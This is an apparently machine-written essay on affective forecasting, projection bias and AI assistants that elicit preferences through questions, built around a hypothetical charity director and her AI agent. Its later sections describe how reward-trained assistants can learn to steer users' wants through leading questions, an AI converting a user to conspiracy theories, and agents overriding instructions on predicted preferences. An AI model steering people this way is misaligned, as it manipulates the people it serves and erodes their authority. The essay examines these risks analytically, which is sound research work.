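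*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) reports the best-known evidence, from students at the University of Texas who rated their happiness from 1 to 7. The 194 students who had never been through a break-up predicted that, on average, they would be at 3.89 two months after one. The 36 whose relationships had ended within the past two months reported 5.42, about the same as the first group's current rating of 5.27. Students without a partner were much better at predicting the effect of finding one. They expected to be at 5.79 after six months, and students in relationships of up to six months reported 5.91.

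The students who made the predictions had not been through the break-ups themselves, and some of those who had may have wanted to leave. Gilbert and colleagues therefore studied the denial of tenure, which hardly anybody chooses. Assistant professors expected their happiness to average 3.42 over the five years after being denied tenure, while former colleagues whom the university had turned down in the past five years reported 4.71. The second figure is rough because it comes from only seven people.

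Gilbert and colleagues list six possible causes, two of which matter most here. One is *focalism*, thinking about one event and forgetting everything else that will be going on. When the director imagines the students dropping out, she doesn't also imagine the opening of the tutoring centre or her own holiday. The other is *immune neglect*. People are good at making the best of bad news, for instance by deciding that a former fiancé was never right for them, but they do this without noticing, so they don't allow for it in advance. Immune neglect applies only to bad outcomes, which would help explain why the students predicted the effects of love better than those of losing it.

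If the director is paying the fees to spare herself months of misery, she may be paying for something she doesn't need. But her recovery by November wouldn't show that cutting the students off had been right, because she might have recovered by persuading herself that they would have dropped out anyway.

### A dispute about the question

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that part of the impact bias comes from how researchers word their questions. In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time after it. Later they report how happy they are in general, with no mention of the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people took the first question to be about how they would feel when they thought of the event, in which case their predictions and later reports were about different feelings.

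One study tested predictions of happiness among 394 students who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 presidential election. McCain's supporters predicted a happiness of about 3 out of 9 if Obama won, whether they were asked about their feelings in general or about his victory. After the election, those who reported their general happiness were 1.44 standard deviations happier than they had predicted. Those who reported their happiness about Obama's victory were almost exactly as unhappy as they had predicted. Among both candidates' supporters, predictions correlated at 0.89 with later feelings about the result but at only 0.30 with later feelings in general.

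In a follow-up, Levine and colleagues asked 99 students to predict their general happiness after an election and then to say what they thought the question meant. At least three-quarters thought it was about the election. Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies, which had 9,870 participants in total. The overestimate averaged 0.80 standard deviations when people reported their general feelings after a delay, and about zero when they reported their feelings about the event right after it.

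Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis had left out contrary studies, miscoded others, and included conditions designed to reduce the bias. With their corrections, the overestimate of how people would feel about an event immediately afterward rose from zero to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies.

*Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2013) disputed the corrections and added an experiment. People who had read only a summary of an article about a child's death predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it. Their predictions averaged 4.92 out of 9. Readers who rated their feelings as soon as they finished the article averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower. Those who first watched a neutral video for two minutes averaged 2.93. A study can therefore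 find a large bias or hardly any, depending on whether people rate their feelings immediately or after watching something else.

Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general happiness later. They disagree about whether people also overestimate how strongly they will feel when thinking about the event. The second kind of feeling is probably more relevant to the director's decision. She wants the students to finish because of what she thinks the charity owes them, not to improve her average mood in November. That judgement is closer to how she would feel when she thought about having let them down. If Levine and colleagues are right, she can predict that feeling fairly well. The agent would then do better to ask "How would you feel about having ended their funding?" than "How would you feel this autumn if we ended it?"

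### Ordinary days and side-by-side comparisons

Break-ups and elections are rare, but most of an agent's questions will be about ordinary work. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, followed 209 people in Australia for a week. Every evening the participants predicted their feelings for the next day on scales from 0 to 100, and during the day they rated their feelings up to nine times. They expected to feel about 3 points more positive and about 6 points more negative than they did. They could roughly predict which days would be better or worse than usual for them. Forecasts for the whole week were less accurate and overstated negative feelings by 16 points.

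Each morning in a second study, 69 people at or from Stanford University named and rated the event they were least looking forward to, then rated it again in the evening. On a scale from 1 to 5, they overestimated their negative feelings by only 0.16 and underestimated their positive ones by only 0.15. However, in 176 of the 703 evening surveys, people said the event had not gone at all as they expected, which limits the use of even a good forecast of one's reaction.

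Overall, people predict their feelings better than the early experiments suggested. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* argues that it is too simple to say people overestimate their future emotions, since some studies have found underestimates and others accurate forecasts. It also reports that 66% of the articles in two meta-analyses focused on inaccuracy, with words such as "error" and "failure" in their titles, so the literature may give a one-sided impression.

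A related error affects one of the remedies for framing, showing the director two complete plans side by side. Hsee and Zhang argued in 2004 that comparing options directly makes people exaggerate how much a difference in quantity will matter to them, because they will later live with one option and have nothing to compare it with. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the original studies with 824 people. One replicated, with people who compared imaginary authors' sales side by side overestimating the difference in happiness between selling 80 books and selling 160, but not between selling none and selling 80. The other, about copying out pleasant or unpleasant words, didn't replicate. If the effect is real, a director who sees "300 hours of tutoring" beside "360 hours" may give the extra 60 more weight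 than she will later. Whether the students finish at all is more like the difference between no books and 80, so a side-by-side comparison should distort her judgment of it less.

### Projection bias

What people want also depends on their state when they are asked, such as whether they are hungry, frightened or cold. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), the economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed that people know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. In their model, the predicted utility of an option in a future state is a weighted average:

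predicted utility = (1 − α) × true utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

Utility is a number for how much an option is worth to a person, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much her current wants bias her prediction of what she will want later. Someone with an α of 0 predicts perfectly, and someone with an α of 1 assumes she will always want what she wants now.

Suppose that a large donor is late with a payment, and the director is afraid that the charity will run out of cash. The agent asks whether to put some spare money into a reserve for next year or spend it on more tutoring. While she is frightened, a large reserve is worth 10 to her. The donor will soon pay, and once she is calm it will be worth only 4. Tutoring is worth 6 to her in either state. If α is 0.5, she predicts:

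Reserve: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7

Tutoring: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6

She tells the agent to build up the reserve. By spring she is calm, the reserve is worth 4 to her, and she wishes she had chosen tutoring.

She would have made the same mistake with any α above 1/3, since her prediction for the reserve is 4 + 6α. If the agent had asked whether she was choosing the reserve only because she was worried, she could have truthfully replied that she had allowed for that. She had marked the reserve down from 10 to 7, but that wasn't enough. Asking again on Friday wouldn't have helped if the donor still hadn't paid.

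A calm person can also misjudge what she will want when she is not calm, so putting off the agent's questions until the director is calm may not prevent the error. Wilson and Gilbert mention shoppers who have just eaten and underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week, and addicts who have just injected heroin and underestimate how much they will crave it later. In the example, a calm director would predict the reserve's value in the next scare as 10 − 6α. With an α of 0.8 this is 5.2, so she would spend the money on tutoring and then badly want it back when the scare came.

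### Snacks, coats and convertibles

Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen tested the idea with food in *Predicting Hunger* (1998). They asked 200 office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack to receive a week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when people are usually hungry. The workers made the choice at one of the same two times of day. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar, over fruit.

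| | Will be hungry at delivery | Will be full at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

The workers understood that they would want different things when hungry, since the time of delivery changed their choices by 30 to 36 percentage points. But their hunger when choosing also changed their choices, by 16 to 22 points, though it should have made no difference to a snack they would get a week later. The model predicts this pattern, but the pattern could also arise if hungry people find it easier to think of what is attractive about chocolate, as query theory would suggest.

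Purchases outside experiments show a similar pattern. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (2007), Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang studied mail orders for cold-weather items such as coats and gloves. Customers were about 4% more likely to return an item if the day they ordered it was 30°F colder. The effect is small, but the returns are useful evidence because the customers were rejecting their own earlier choice. In *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (2015), Meghan Busse and colleagues found, across more than 40 million sales, that people bought more convertibles in unusually warm weather and more four-wheel-drive vehicles after snow, although the weather on the day of purchase should hardly matter for a car that lasts for years.

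Busse and colleagues think either projection bias or salience could explain their results. Sunshine might make buyers overestimate how much they will enjoy an open roof in February, or it might make the roof the first thing they notice. An agent would respond differently to each. If the late payment has made the director think only of cash, the agent can remind her of what the tutoring would do. If she has considered both the cash and the tutoring but misjudges how she will feel in spring, a reminder won't correct her, but a record of her past decisions might. If the minutes show that she built up a reserve during a scare two years ago and released it three months later, the agent can point this out before she decides.

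### What a later complaint can mean

Suppose the director says in the spring, "I never wanted all this money sitting in the bank." She could mean any of three things, and the agent should respond differently to each.

She may have wanted the reserve because she wrongly expected it to be worth a lot to her. In that case, the agent carried out a real decision, and the remedy is better information or better timing next time.

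Her tastes may have changed in a way that even a better forecast would have missed. Over the winter she might have sat in on some tutoring sessions and come to care about them much more than before. In that case, her answer in the autumn was correct for the person she was then, and the agent only needs her new instruction. The psychology of basic values suggests that her general values will change slowly, but how much she cares about one programme can change in an afternoon.

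Or she may never have held the view. Perhaps she typed "reserve, fine" to dismiss a notification, or chose it during one of the brief shifts people go through while deciding. In that case the agent acted on something that wasn't an intention, and its mistake was in how it asked or how readily it treated her reply as settled.

Her complaint won't show which of these happened, and she may not know herself, since by spring she may remember doubts she never had. The agent could have asked her in the autumn what she expected the reserve to do for the charity and written down her answer. If she had said, "It will let me sleep until the donor pays, and I'll still be glad of it next year", and then wasn't glad of it, the record would point to a bad forecast. If she had only said "fine", the record would leave open whether she had ever made up her mind. Even a detailed answer is imperfect evidence,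 because people can invent reasons for choices they didn't make, as the participants in the choice blindness experiments did.

### An intention is not a forecast

A mistaken forecast doesn't by itself cancel an intention. Someone can intend to visit a dying relative while expecting to hate it. If the visit turns out to be pleasant, she was wrong about her feelings but still did what she intended. Likewise, the director may intend to pay the students' fees because the charity promised to. If she also expected to feel proud of it, and by autumn she feels little, the promise is still a reason to pay.

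Some intentions do depend on a forecast. If the director wants the reserve only because she thinks it will keep her from worrying, her intention is a relativized commitment in Cohen and Levesque's sense, and she can drop it once that belief turns out to be false. But the intention stands until she drops it, and by spring she may have another reason to keep the reserve, such as a roof that needs repairing or a promise to the accountant. An agent that notices she is no longer worried should tell her so and ask whether she still wants the reserve. If it released the money without asking because her forecast had failed, it would be guessing that she had no other reason to keep it.

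The agent should show the same restraint when it predicts regret. Suppose it has seen several cash scares and correctly expects that the director will wish she had chosen tutoring. It should tell her so while she is deciding. But she doesn't prefer tutoring yet and hasn't told the agent to choose it. If the agent acted on that future preference against her current instruction, it would be replacing the answer she gave with one it had predicted.

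### Earlier answers against later ones

When an earlier answer and a later one conflict, there is a good case for following the later one. By spring the director knows how it feels to be calm with a large reserve, which she could only imagine in the autumn. She is also the one running the charity now. If an AI that is meant to follow instructions followed an old answer over a new one, its principal could no longer correct it, and Herd counts being correctable among the main advantages of such an AI.

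But a later answer isn't always a better one. When Read and van Leeuwen's snacks arrived, the workers could change their choice, and many who had ordered fruit took something unhealthy, such as chocolate, instead. It is hard to say they had really wanted the chocolate all along, since they had decided against it a week earlier, with time to think. It is often just as hard to say that someone who gives an order in a panic really wants what they ask for. If the director had a scare after settling on tutoring, the later answer would be the one given out of fear.

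Philosophers have argued about a much harder version of this conflict. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin considered a person who signs a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she develops dementia, and who then seems happy once she has it. He thought doctors should follow the directive because she made it when she could still judge her life as a whole. Rebecca Dresser replied that the patient in front of the doctors has interests that a decision made years earlier may not take into account. Dworkin's argument for favouring the earlier decision depends on the patient having since lost the ability to judge her life as a whole, so it doesn't apply to the director, who still has that ability in spring and even during the scare.

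People can also decide in advance how others should treat their later answers. Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while he could hear the Sirens. A calm director might tell the agent, "If I get frightened about money and tell you to cancel the tutoring, wait two days and ask me again." The agent would respect both answers by delaying the later order without refusing it. An instruction to ignore her would be riskier, because the agent would have to judge whether she was panicking or had learned something new, such as that the donor had gone bankrupt. If it misjudged, she would have no way to stop it.

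Without such an instruction, the agent should usually follow the director's latest considered answer on anything that is still open. A new answer doesn't undo what the agent has already done on the earlier one, and other people may have relied on those actions. If the agent has promised the students their fees and the director then changes her mind, the students now have a claim too, so the conflict is no longer only between two of her answers.

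### How long an answer has to last

Persistence requires that the director's answer still hold when the agent acts and when the result arrives. The stability that Bratman describes is usually enough for the answer to hold until the agent acts. Holding until the result arrives is more demanding. If this means that the director must be glad of the outcome, no principal can guarantee it, and neither can anyone who decides something for herself. It is more reasonable to require that her answer last for as long as it is hard to reverse.

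Moving money into the reserve doesn't require a very durable answer from the director, because the agent can move it back if she changes her mind in the spring, though the charity will have lost some months of tutoring. Spending the same money on tutoring requires a more durable answer, because the money will be gone if a real shortage follows. Sending the letters that end the students' funding requires the most durable answer, since a student who has left her course and taken a job may not be able to return.

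An agent can sometimes make a decision easier to reverse. It could suggest paying the students' fees for one term and asking the director again in December, when she will know more about the charity's cash and her own feelings. That would protect her if she has wrongly predicted what she will want, but the students would have to begin the year without knowing whether they could finish it.

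## AI assistants trained to ask questions

Researchers who train an AI assistant to ask good questions have to score the questions, and every scoring method assumes something about the user. One method assumes that users know everything they want but leave some of it out. Another assumes that they can't know until they have seen some possibilities. The charity's end date fits the first assumption, and the question of what should happen to the students fits the second better.

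### Recovering what the user left out

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes an early method that needed no special training. In generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model is prompted to interview people about what they want. Some of the 388 participants spent five minutes answering GPT-4's questions about which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Others wrote a description of their views or labelled examples. Everyone then judged test cases, and the model tried to predict their judgements. On a measure that also rewarded speed, open-ended questions led to better predictions than people's own descriptions for articles and email addresses, and to about equally good ones for stealing bread.

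Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a model to choose its questions. They score a question by its *value of information*, which is how much better the assistant can expect to do after hearing the answer than by acting at once:

V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the answer, y is the outcome the assistant produces, and U(y) is how much that outcome is worth to the user. E is a probability-weighted average over everything the assistant considers possible, and max_y means the assistant picks the outcome with the highest expected worth.

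Suppose the charity's agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the programme ends in August and a 40% chance that it ends in July. The right date is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Guessing August has an expected value of 0.6 and asking has one of 1, so the question is worth 0.4. A question about which bank form to use is worth nothing, because the director would be equally happy with either.

An assistant can seldom calculate V exactly, so Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, by trial and error. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and had another model turn the rest into a short request. The assistant could question a simulated user, which had the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote its own description and earned a reward:

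reward = missing details that the assistant recovered / all missing details

The untrained model recovered 27.7% of the missing details when it could ask one question per detail, and the trained model recovered 78.2%. When neither could ask anything, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6% respectively, so training had made the model better at asking about missing details but not at guessing them.

The researchers then tested both models with 76 people over 456 sessions. In each session, a participant looked at a photograph, described it for an image generator, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. With the trained model, people answered an average of 2.81 questions, compared with 4.90 for the untrained one, and finished about a minute and a half sooner. The trained model's questions also brought the final descriptions and images closer to the originals. But its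 questions and people's answers were longer, so the average conversation grew from 195 words to 267.

The participants could look at the photograph the whole time, so if the assistant asked what colour the car was, they could check. The director can do the same when the agent asks about the end date and she has the board's minutes in front of her. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that the photograph gave people a stable target, and that people who delegate work may have uncertain or changing preferences. Their results are good evidence that training helps an assistant ask about things the user can look up or remember.

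### Users who cannot answer yet

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts with an example in which someone asks for a personal essay with a "unique tone" but doesn't know what kind of tone when the assistant asks. After reading one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, they realize that they want something revealing but restrained.

To train a model for such users, Kim and colleagues built simulated ones. They took an existing story, article or drawing, had a language model list its specific features, and arranged these in trees that run from general to specific, such as from "includes an animal" to "includes a pet" to "includes a cat". They call each item an intent. At first the simulated user has discovered only a few general intents, and it can state only what it has discovered. It can discover "includes a cat" only after "includes a pet".

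An assistant can reveal the user's next intent by asking about it directly or by writing a draft that satisfies it. Asking "What type of pet?" reveals nothing, because the user can't answer yet, but a story about a cat reveals the intent. A story about a dog may help a little, since enough near misses lead the user to recognize what it wants. The assistant earns one point for each newly discovered intent and loses up to one point for a long reply.

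The table shows the percentage of hidden intents that each of several versions of Llama-3.1-8B had brought out after five turns. It leaves out intents that every model found or that none did.

| Model | Stories | Articles | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Untrained, with a prompt to help users discover intents | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| CollabLLM, trained mainly to ask clarifying questions | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
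| DiscoverLLM | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |

CollabLLM did slightly worse than the untrained model on all three tasks. The prompt didn't help Llama either, because it mostly led the model to ask questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. The same prompt led Qwen3-8B to offer concrete options, and its score for stories rose from 35.2 to 39.0. But a version of Qwen that learned to offer choices on most turns scored only 34.9. The best version, which scored 45.2, alternated between offering choices and developing one of them.

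These results partly follow from the simulation's design, since any assistant that relies on open questions will do badly with a simulated user that can't answer them. But there is some evidence that real people are like this too. In *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026), 25 people imagined buying a sweater while an AI agent asked them about ten features, such as neckline and material. All of them asked for examples or an explanation on at least one feature. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

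Saracay and colleagues counted any written answer as a preference, so these figures include both people who recognized what they had always liked and people who decided on the spot. Their benchmark, CoShop, has the same ambiguity. The paper argues that agents should help users construct preferences, but each simulated shopper has one target item in the catalogue from the start, and the agent's job is to teach the shopper enough to recognize it.

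Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may begin with no direction and build their intents entirely through the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over the result. Their simulation models discovery rather than construction, so the assistant can bring out only what the user is already disposed towards. If the user's intent tree specifies a cat, showing the user dogs will never make them want one. The simulation therefore cannot represent someone who would have been happy with whichever animal she saw first.

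### What satisfied users can show

Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction at 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the untrained model with the prompt. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between DiscoverLLM and the untrained model without the prompt was one person. DiscoverLLM's users tended to finish sooner and were already more satisfied after three turns.

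Some of them felt that the model "anticipated what I was thinking". They may already have had these ideas in some vague form. But people who adopt a suggestion can also come to feel that it was theirs, as some participants in the choice blindness experiments did with answers they had never given. Only four of the 75 conversations contained a clear reversal of an earlier preference. Kim and colleagues take this as support for their assumption that users keep the intents they discover, but people may also keep an intent they have just constructed.

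Satisfaction is an especially doubtful measure when an assistant asks questions, because the questions may raise it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant replied. This group was more satisfied and felt better understood than the others, but spent less time checking the replies and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. They were most likely to miss a mistake when the assistant had asked about that part of the decision. The questions may not be the only cause, since this group also got replies tailored to their answers.

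### When a question changes what the user wants

Pranav M R and colleagues' formula treats U, the worth of each outcome to the user, as fixed. The assistant may be unsure what U is, but asking can't change it. On this assumption a question can waste time but never do other harm, for the following reason:

E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] ≥ max_y E_o[ E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] = max_y E[U(y) | h]

The first step holds because an assistant that chooses after hearing the answer can expect to do at least as well as one that chooses before. The second step holds only if asking the question does not change the expected worth of each outcome, averaged over the possible answers. It can fail if the question changes what the user wants. V then combines what the assistant learned with how much easier or harder the user has become to please.

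An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the director has no settled want about the students and could come to want either of two things. If she comes to want them to finish, the agent can satisfy her to a degree of only 0.6, because the universities bill at different times and some payments will go wrong. If she comes to want their funding to end, the agent can satisfy her to a degree of 0.9, because each student needs only one letter. The agent can ask one of two questions:

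| Question | Chance she wants them to finish | Chance she wants funding to end | Expected satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What should happen to the current students?" | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69 |
| "Shall I end all the payments together, to keep the closure simple?" | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.84 |

An agent that maximizes her satisfaction with the result will ask the second question. The agent learns no more from it than from the first, but it scores better because it makes her more likely to want what the agent can easily provide. Subtracting the score the agent would have received without asking doesn't change this, because that score is the same for both questions.

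Now suppose that what she wanted was already fixed before the agent asked, with a 70% chance that she wanted the students to finish, and that she would answer either question truthfully. Both questions then score 0.69, so the agent gains nothing by asking the leading one. It has an incentive to steer her only when the question it chooses can influence her answer.

Neither Pranav M R and colleagues' model nor DiscoverLLM could have learned during training to steer users' wants, or to avoid steering them, because the simulated users' wants never changed. The risk would be greater if developers applied similar scores to real people. Someone who sees an assistant's suggestions may adopt requirements she would never have missed, and a reward for each newly stated intent would count every one of them as a success. Training reinforces whatever kinds of question tend to come before high scores, so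 an assistant could learn to steer people without deceiving them or planning to manipulate them.

### AI systems that can influence their own rewards

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in general. The usual mathematical model of an AI acting step by step, a Markov decision process, has one fixed reward function. The paper replaces that function with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world, so the same action can be good by one of the person's reward functions and bad by another.

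In the simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, but seeing them would make him a conspiracy theorist who wants more. The AI loses 100 points the first time it shows them to him and gains 100 each time after that. If its score is the sum of Bob's reactions as they happen, then over three or more steps its best policy is to convert him.

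They also prove a more general result for people who have two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the original set. If the long-run average reward available after the change exceeds the best available without it by more than some margin ε, an AI that adds up the person's momentary reactions will have an incentive to cause the change, as long as it plans far enough ahead. Making it plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but not all. Clickbait, for example, brings reward immediately, and only an AI that looks further ahead will account for the resulting loss of trust.

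Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's evaluations should count. Four of them show the range:

| Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI may gain by making her later self easier to please |
| The person at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The AI may hold her to wants she would have outgrown |
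| Every version of her that the AI could bring about | The AI may have to do nothing |

All eight either allowed influence that seems undesirable or made the AI too cautious to be useful. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the standard way of training language models on human feedback resembles the second row, because raters judge a reply only after reading it. The charity's agent would score best under this method by asking the leading question, since the director will probably be content by the end.

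Scoring by her initial evaluation doesn't solve the problem, because she had no view about the students at the start. Carroll and colleagues' model gives the person a complete reward function at every moment. It can describe an AI that replaces one want with another, but it doesn't quite fit an AI that helps someone form a want they didn't have.

The last row of the table is *ParetoUD*, a rule that Carroll and colleagues propose themselves. It permits a course of action only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. It would probably stop the agent from ending the students' funding, because a director who had come to side with them would rather it had done nothing. But it would also stop the agent from committing £40,000 to their fees, because a director who had come to side with tutoring would object. Doing nothing also affects the students, because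 their fees still fall due.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, discuss this work and reject ParetoUD as so cautious that it would often recommend inaction. They treat asking about preferences as an intervention that helps to form them. They think an AI can't avoid this influence, so developers should limit it. Their model separates what an AI does from how it presents information, frames options and asks for input. For the director, this would distinguish the letters the agent sends from the questions that led to them. The AI may then pursue a person's well-being only within limits, including how far it shifts her preferences and how strongly she would reject the result afterwards. The second limit alone wouldn't catch successful steering, because someone whose wants have changed to fit the result won't reject it. *Constructive Alignment* sketches a theory and leaves open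 how to measure these things in real people.

According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), assistants that adapt to each user can, like other alignment methods, mistakenly treat the preferences they currently infer as a fixed target. An assistant that learned from the director's replies to its own leading questions would conclude that she likes simple closures, and would have more reason to suggest one next time.

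### Telling discovery from construction

Carroll and colleagues say that an AI influences a person if her reward function develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing. By that definition, even the most neutral question influences the director if she forms an intention in reply. Comparing two reasonable ways of asking is more informative, because it shows how much her intention depends on which one the assistant chooses.

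Researchers could make this comparison by recruiting directors who face the same decision and randomly assigning them to two groups. One group would first discuss paying the fees in full or for one more year, and the other would first discuss ending the funding or finding the students other funders. Everyone would then choose from all four options. Both groups would need the same facts, since a director may learn something new from an option such as finding other funders.

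If the conversation only uncovers what directors already want, the two groups should make similar choices once everyone has seen every option. If 60% of the first group but only 35% of the second chose to pay the fees in full, at least 25% of directors would have chosen differently in the other group, because the options they saw first helped determine their answer. Asking the question again later, as some tests of consistency do, couldn't show this, since an intention formed during the conversation can also be stable.

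Equal results would be less conclusive, because the first set of options might push some directors towards paying and others away from it. The same problem limits a check that Li and colleagues ran on GATE. They compared people whom the model had interviewed with people who had only written a description of their views, and found that about the same share of each group said "yes" to each test case. This is some reassurance that the interviews didn't push everyone in one direction, but the model asked different people different questions, so its effects could have cancelled out. Spending up to five minutes writing the description may also have shaped the comparison group's views. A third group that went straight to the test cases would have helped.

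Researchers could also look for evidence of what people wanted before the assistant spoke, such as a budget or an old email. Asking people beforehand is riskier, because that question might form the intention too. To check for this, researchers could ask only half of the participants beforehand and see whether the two halves make different choices.

Testing whether an assistant tends to steer users would be easier, because simulated users would be enough if what they want could change. Suppose Kim and colleagues' simulated user could come to want either a cat or a dog, depending on which it saw first, and the assistant was much better at writing about dogs. An assistant that kept showing dogs first would be steering the user towards what it does well. Researchers could then make the assistant better at writing about cats than dogs and see whether it started showing cats first.

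## Whether an intention formed through an AI's questions carries the principal's authority

An experiment of this kind might find that what a quarter of directors do about their students depends on which options an assistant shows first. Each of those directors would still have given an answer, and her agent would need to know whether it could act on that answer.

Authority here means an answer's standing to permit and direct what the AI does. An answer can do one without the other. "Use whichever bank form you like" permits several actions without directing any of them. "Let them finish" permits the agent to pay the students' fees and also directs it to keep paying.

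### Deciding when somebody asks

People with authority exercise it mostly by answering questions. A board votes on a motion that a manager wrote, often about something most members first learned of from the meeting papers. A patient who has never thought about her gallbladder agrees to surgery ten minutes after a surgeon explains the options. If a decision counted only when it reported an earlier intention, few decisions by boards or patients would count. If Moran is right that answering such a question is a way of making up one's mind, the director's "yes" is an act of deciding, as one would expect an authorization to be.

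Under the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, an agent can have authority to act on a wish that it prompted the principal to express. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an agent has actual authority to take an action when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to do so. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a legal agent, so these rules apply to an AI only by analogy.

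A principal can also *ratify* an act by approving it after an agent has done it without authority. The law then treats the act as if she had authorized it from the start. Suppose the charity's agent had promised the students their fees without asking, and the director approved when she found out. Her approval would bind the charity even though she had no intention about the students when the agent acted. So authority doesn't depend on the existence premise, at least in law.

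Ratification also shows how much the way an agent obtains approval matters in law. A principal can generally escape a ratification she gave without knowing the important facts. She must accept or reject the whole transaction, and she can't ratify so late that it would be unfair to outsiders. If an agent asks, "I have already told the families. Is that all right?", the question is heavily loaded, because saying no would mean breaking the news to them twice. The principal's approval would permit what the agent did, but wouldn't mean she had directed it.

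### When another fair question would have brought the opposite answer

Suppose the agent could fairly word its question in two ways, and the director would protect the students if asked one way and choose tutoring if asked the other. The agent had to pick a wording, so it made part of the decision.

In *Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects* (2011), the philosopher Jason Hanna argued that if someone would consent to an act under one description but refuse it under another that is equally informative, her consent has no bearing on whether others may go ahead. This conclusion is drastic but hard to dismiss, because the only thing that favours the description she heard over the other is that she heard it.

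Medical consent is the closest settled practice. In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery offered better odds of living five years but carried a risk of dying during or soon after the operation. Radiation was chosen by 18% of people when the figures gave the number of patients who survived, and by 44% when they gave the number who died. The wording affected doctors as much as patients. Hospitals have known about this effect for decades and still treat a patient's signature as permission to operate.

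A settled practice can be mistaken, so this doesn't refute Hanna. But medicine has a default that the charity lacks. If a patient's consent doesn't count, the surgeon leaves her alone, and her right not to be cut open remains intact. If the director's answer doesn't count, either the agent decides what happens to the students, or nobody does and their fees go unpaid. Discounting the answer because the agent influenced it would then leave the agent with more influence.

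Eric Chwang's *Consent's Been Framed* (2016) takes a more moderate view. Chwang compares framing to ignorance, which can also undermine consent. Doctors remedy ignorance by informing the patient, and they can remedy framing by giving her both descriptions before she chooses. The agent can likewise show the director both versions. If she finds that her answer still depends on which she read last, she has learned that the decision is very close for her. She can then choose knowing this, and it would be strange to say that the choice wasn't hers.

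This reply works best when the asker doesn't know what effect the wording will have. A human assistant who mentions the fees first may influence the director, but only by accident. An AI that has read her emails for two years may be able to predict her answer to each version. If it chooses a wording on that basis, it has chosen her answer, and it has less reason than the human assistant to believe that she wishes it to act. Actual authority rests on that belief.

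### How a person came to want something

Philosophers disagree about whether the history of a desire matters to autonomy. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt looked at how a person's desires relate to one another. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act, while a willing addict has the same craving and is glad of it. On this account, the director's decision is her own if she wants the students to finish and also wants to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt later said that how a person came to identify with a desire makes no difference to whether she acts freely on it.

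That supports the defender of asking, but it may also permit too much influence by the agent. If an agent talked the director into ending the payments and being proud of her toughness, Frankfurt's account would give no grounds for faulting the decision.

Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about dementia) therefore added a condition he called *procedural independence*. A person has to be able to reflect on her desires and accept or change them, without anyone having subverted her reflection. Applying this condition requires distinguishing influences that subvert reflection from those that improve it. Reminding the director of the promise seems to improve her reflection, but reminding her three times on the morning of the vote is harder to classify.

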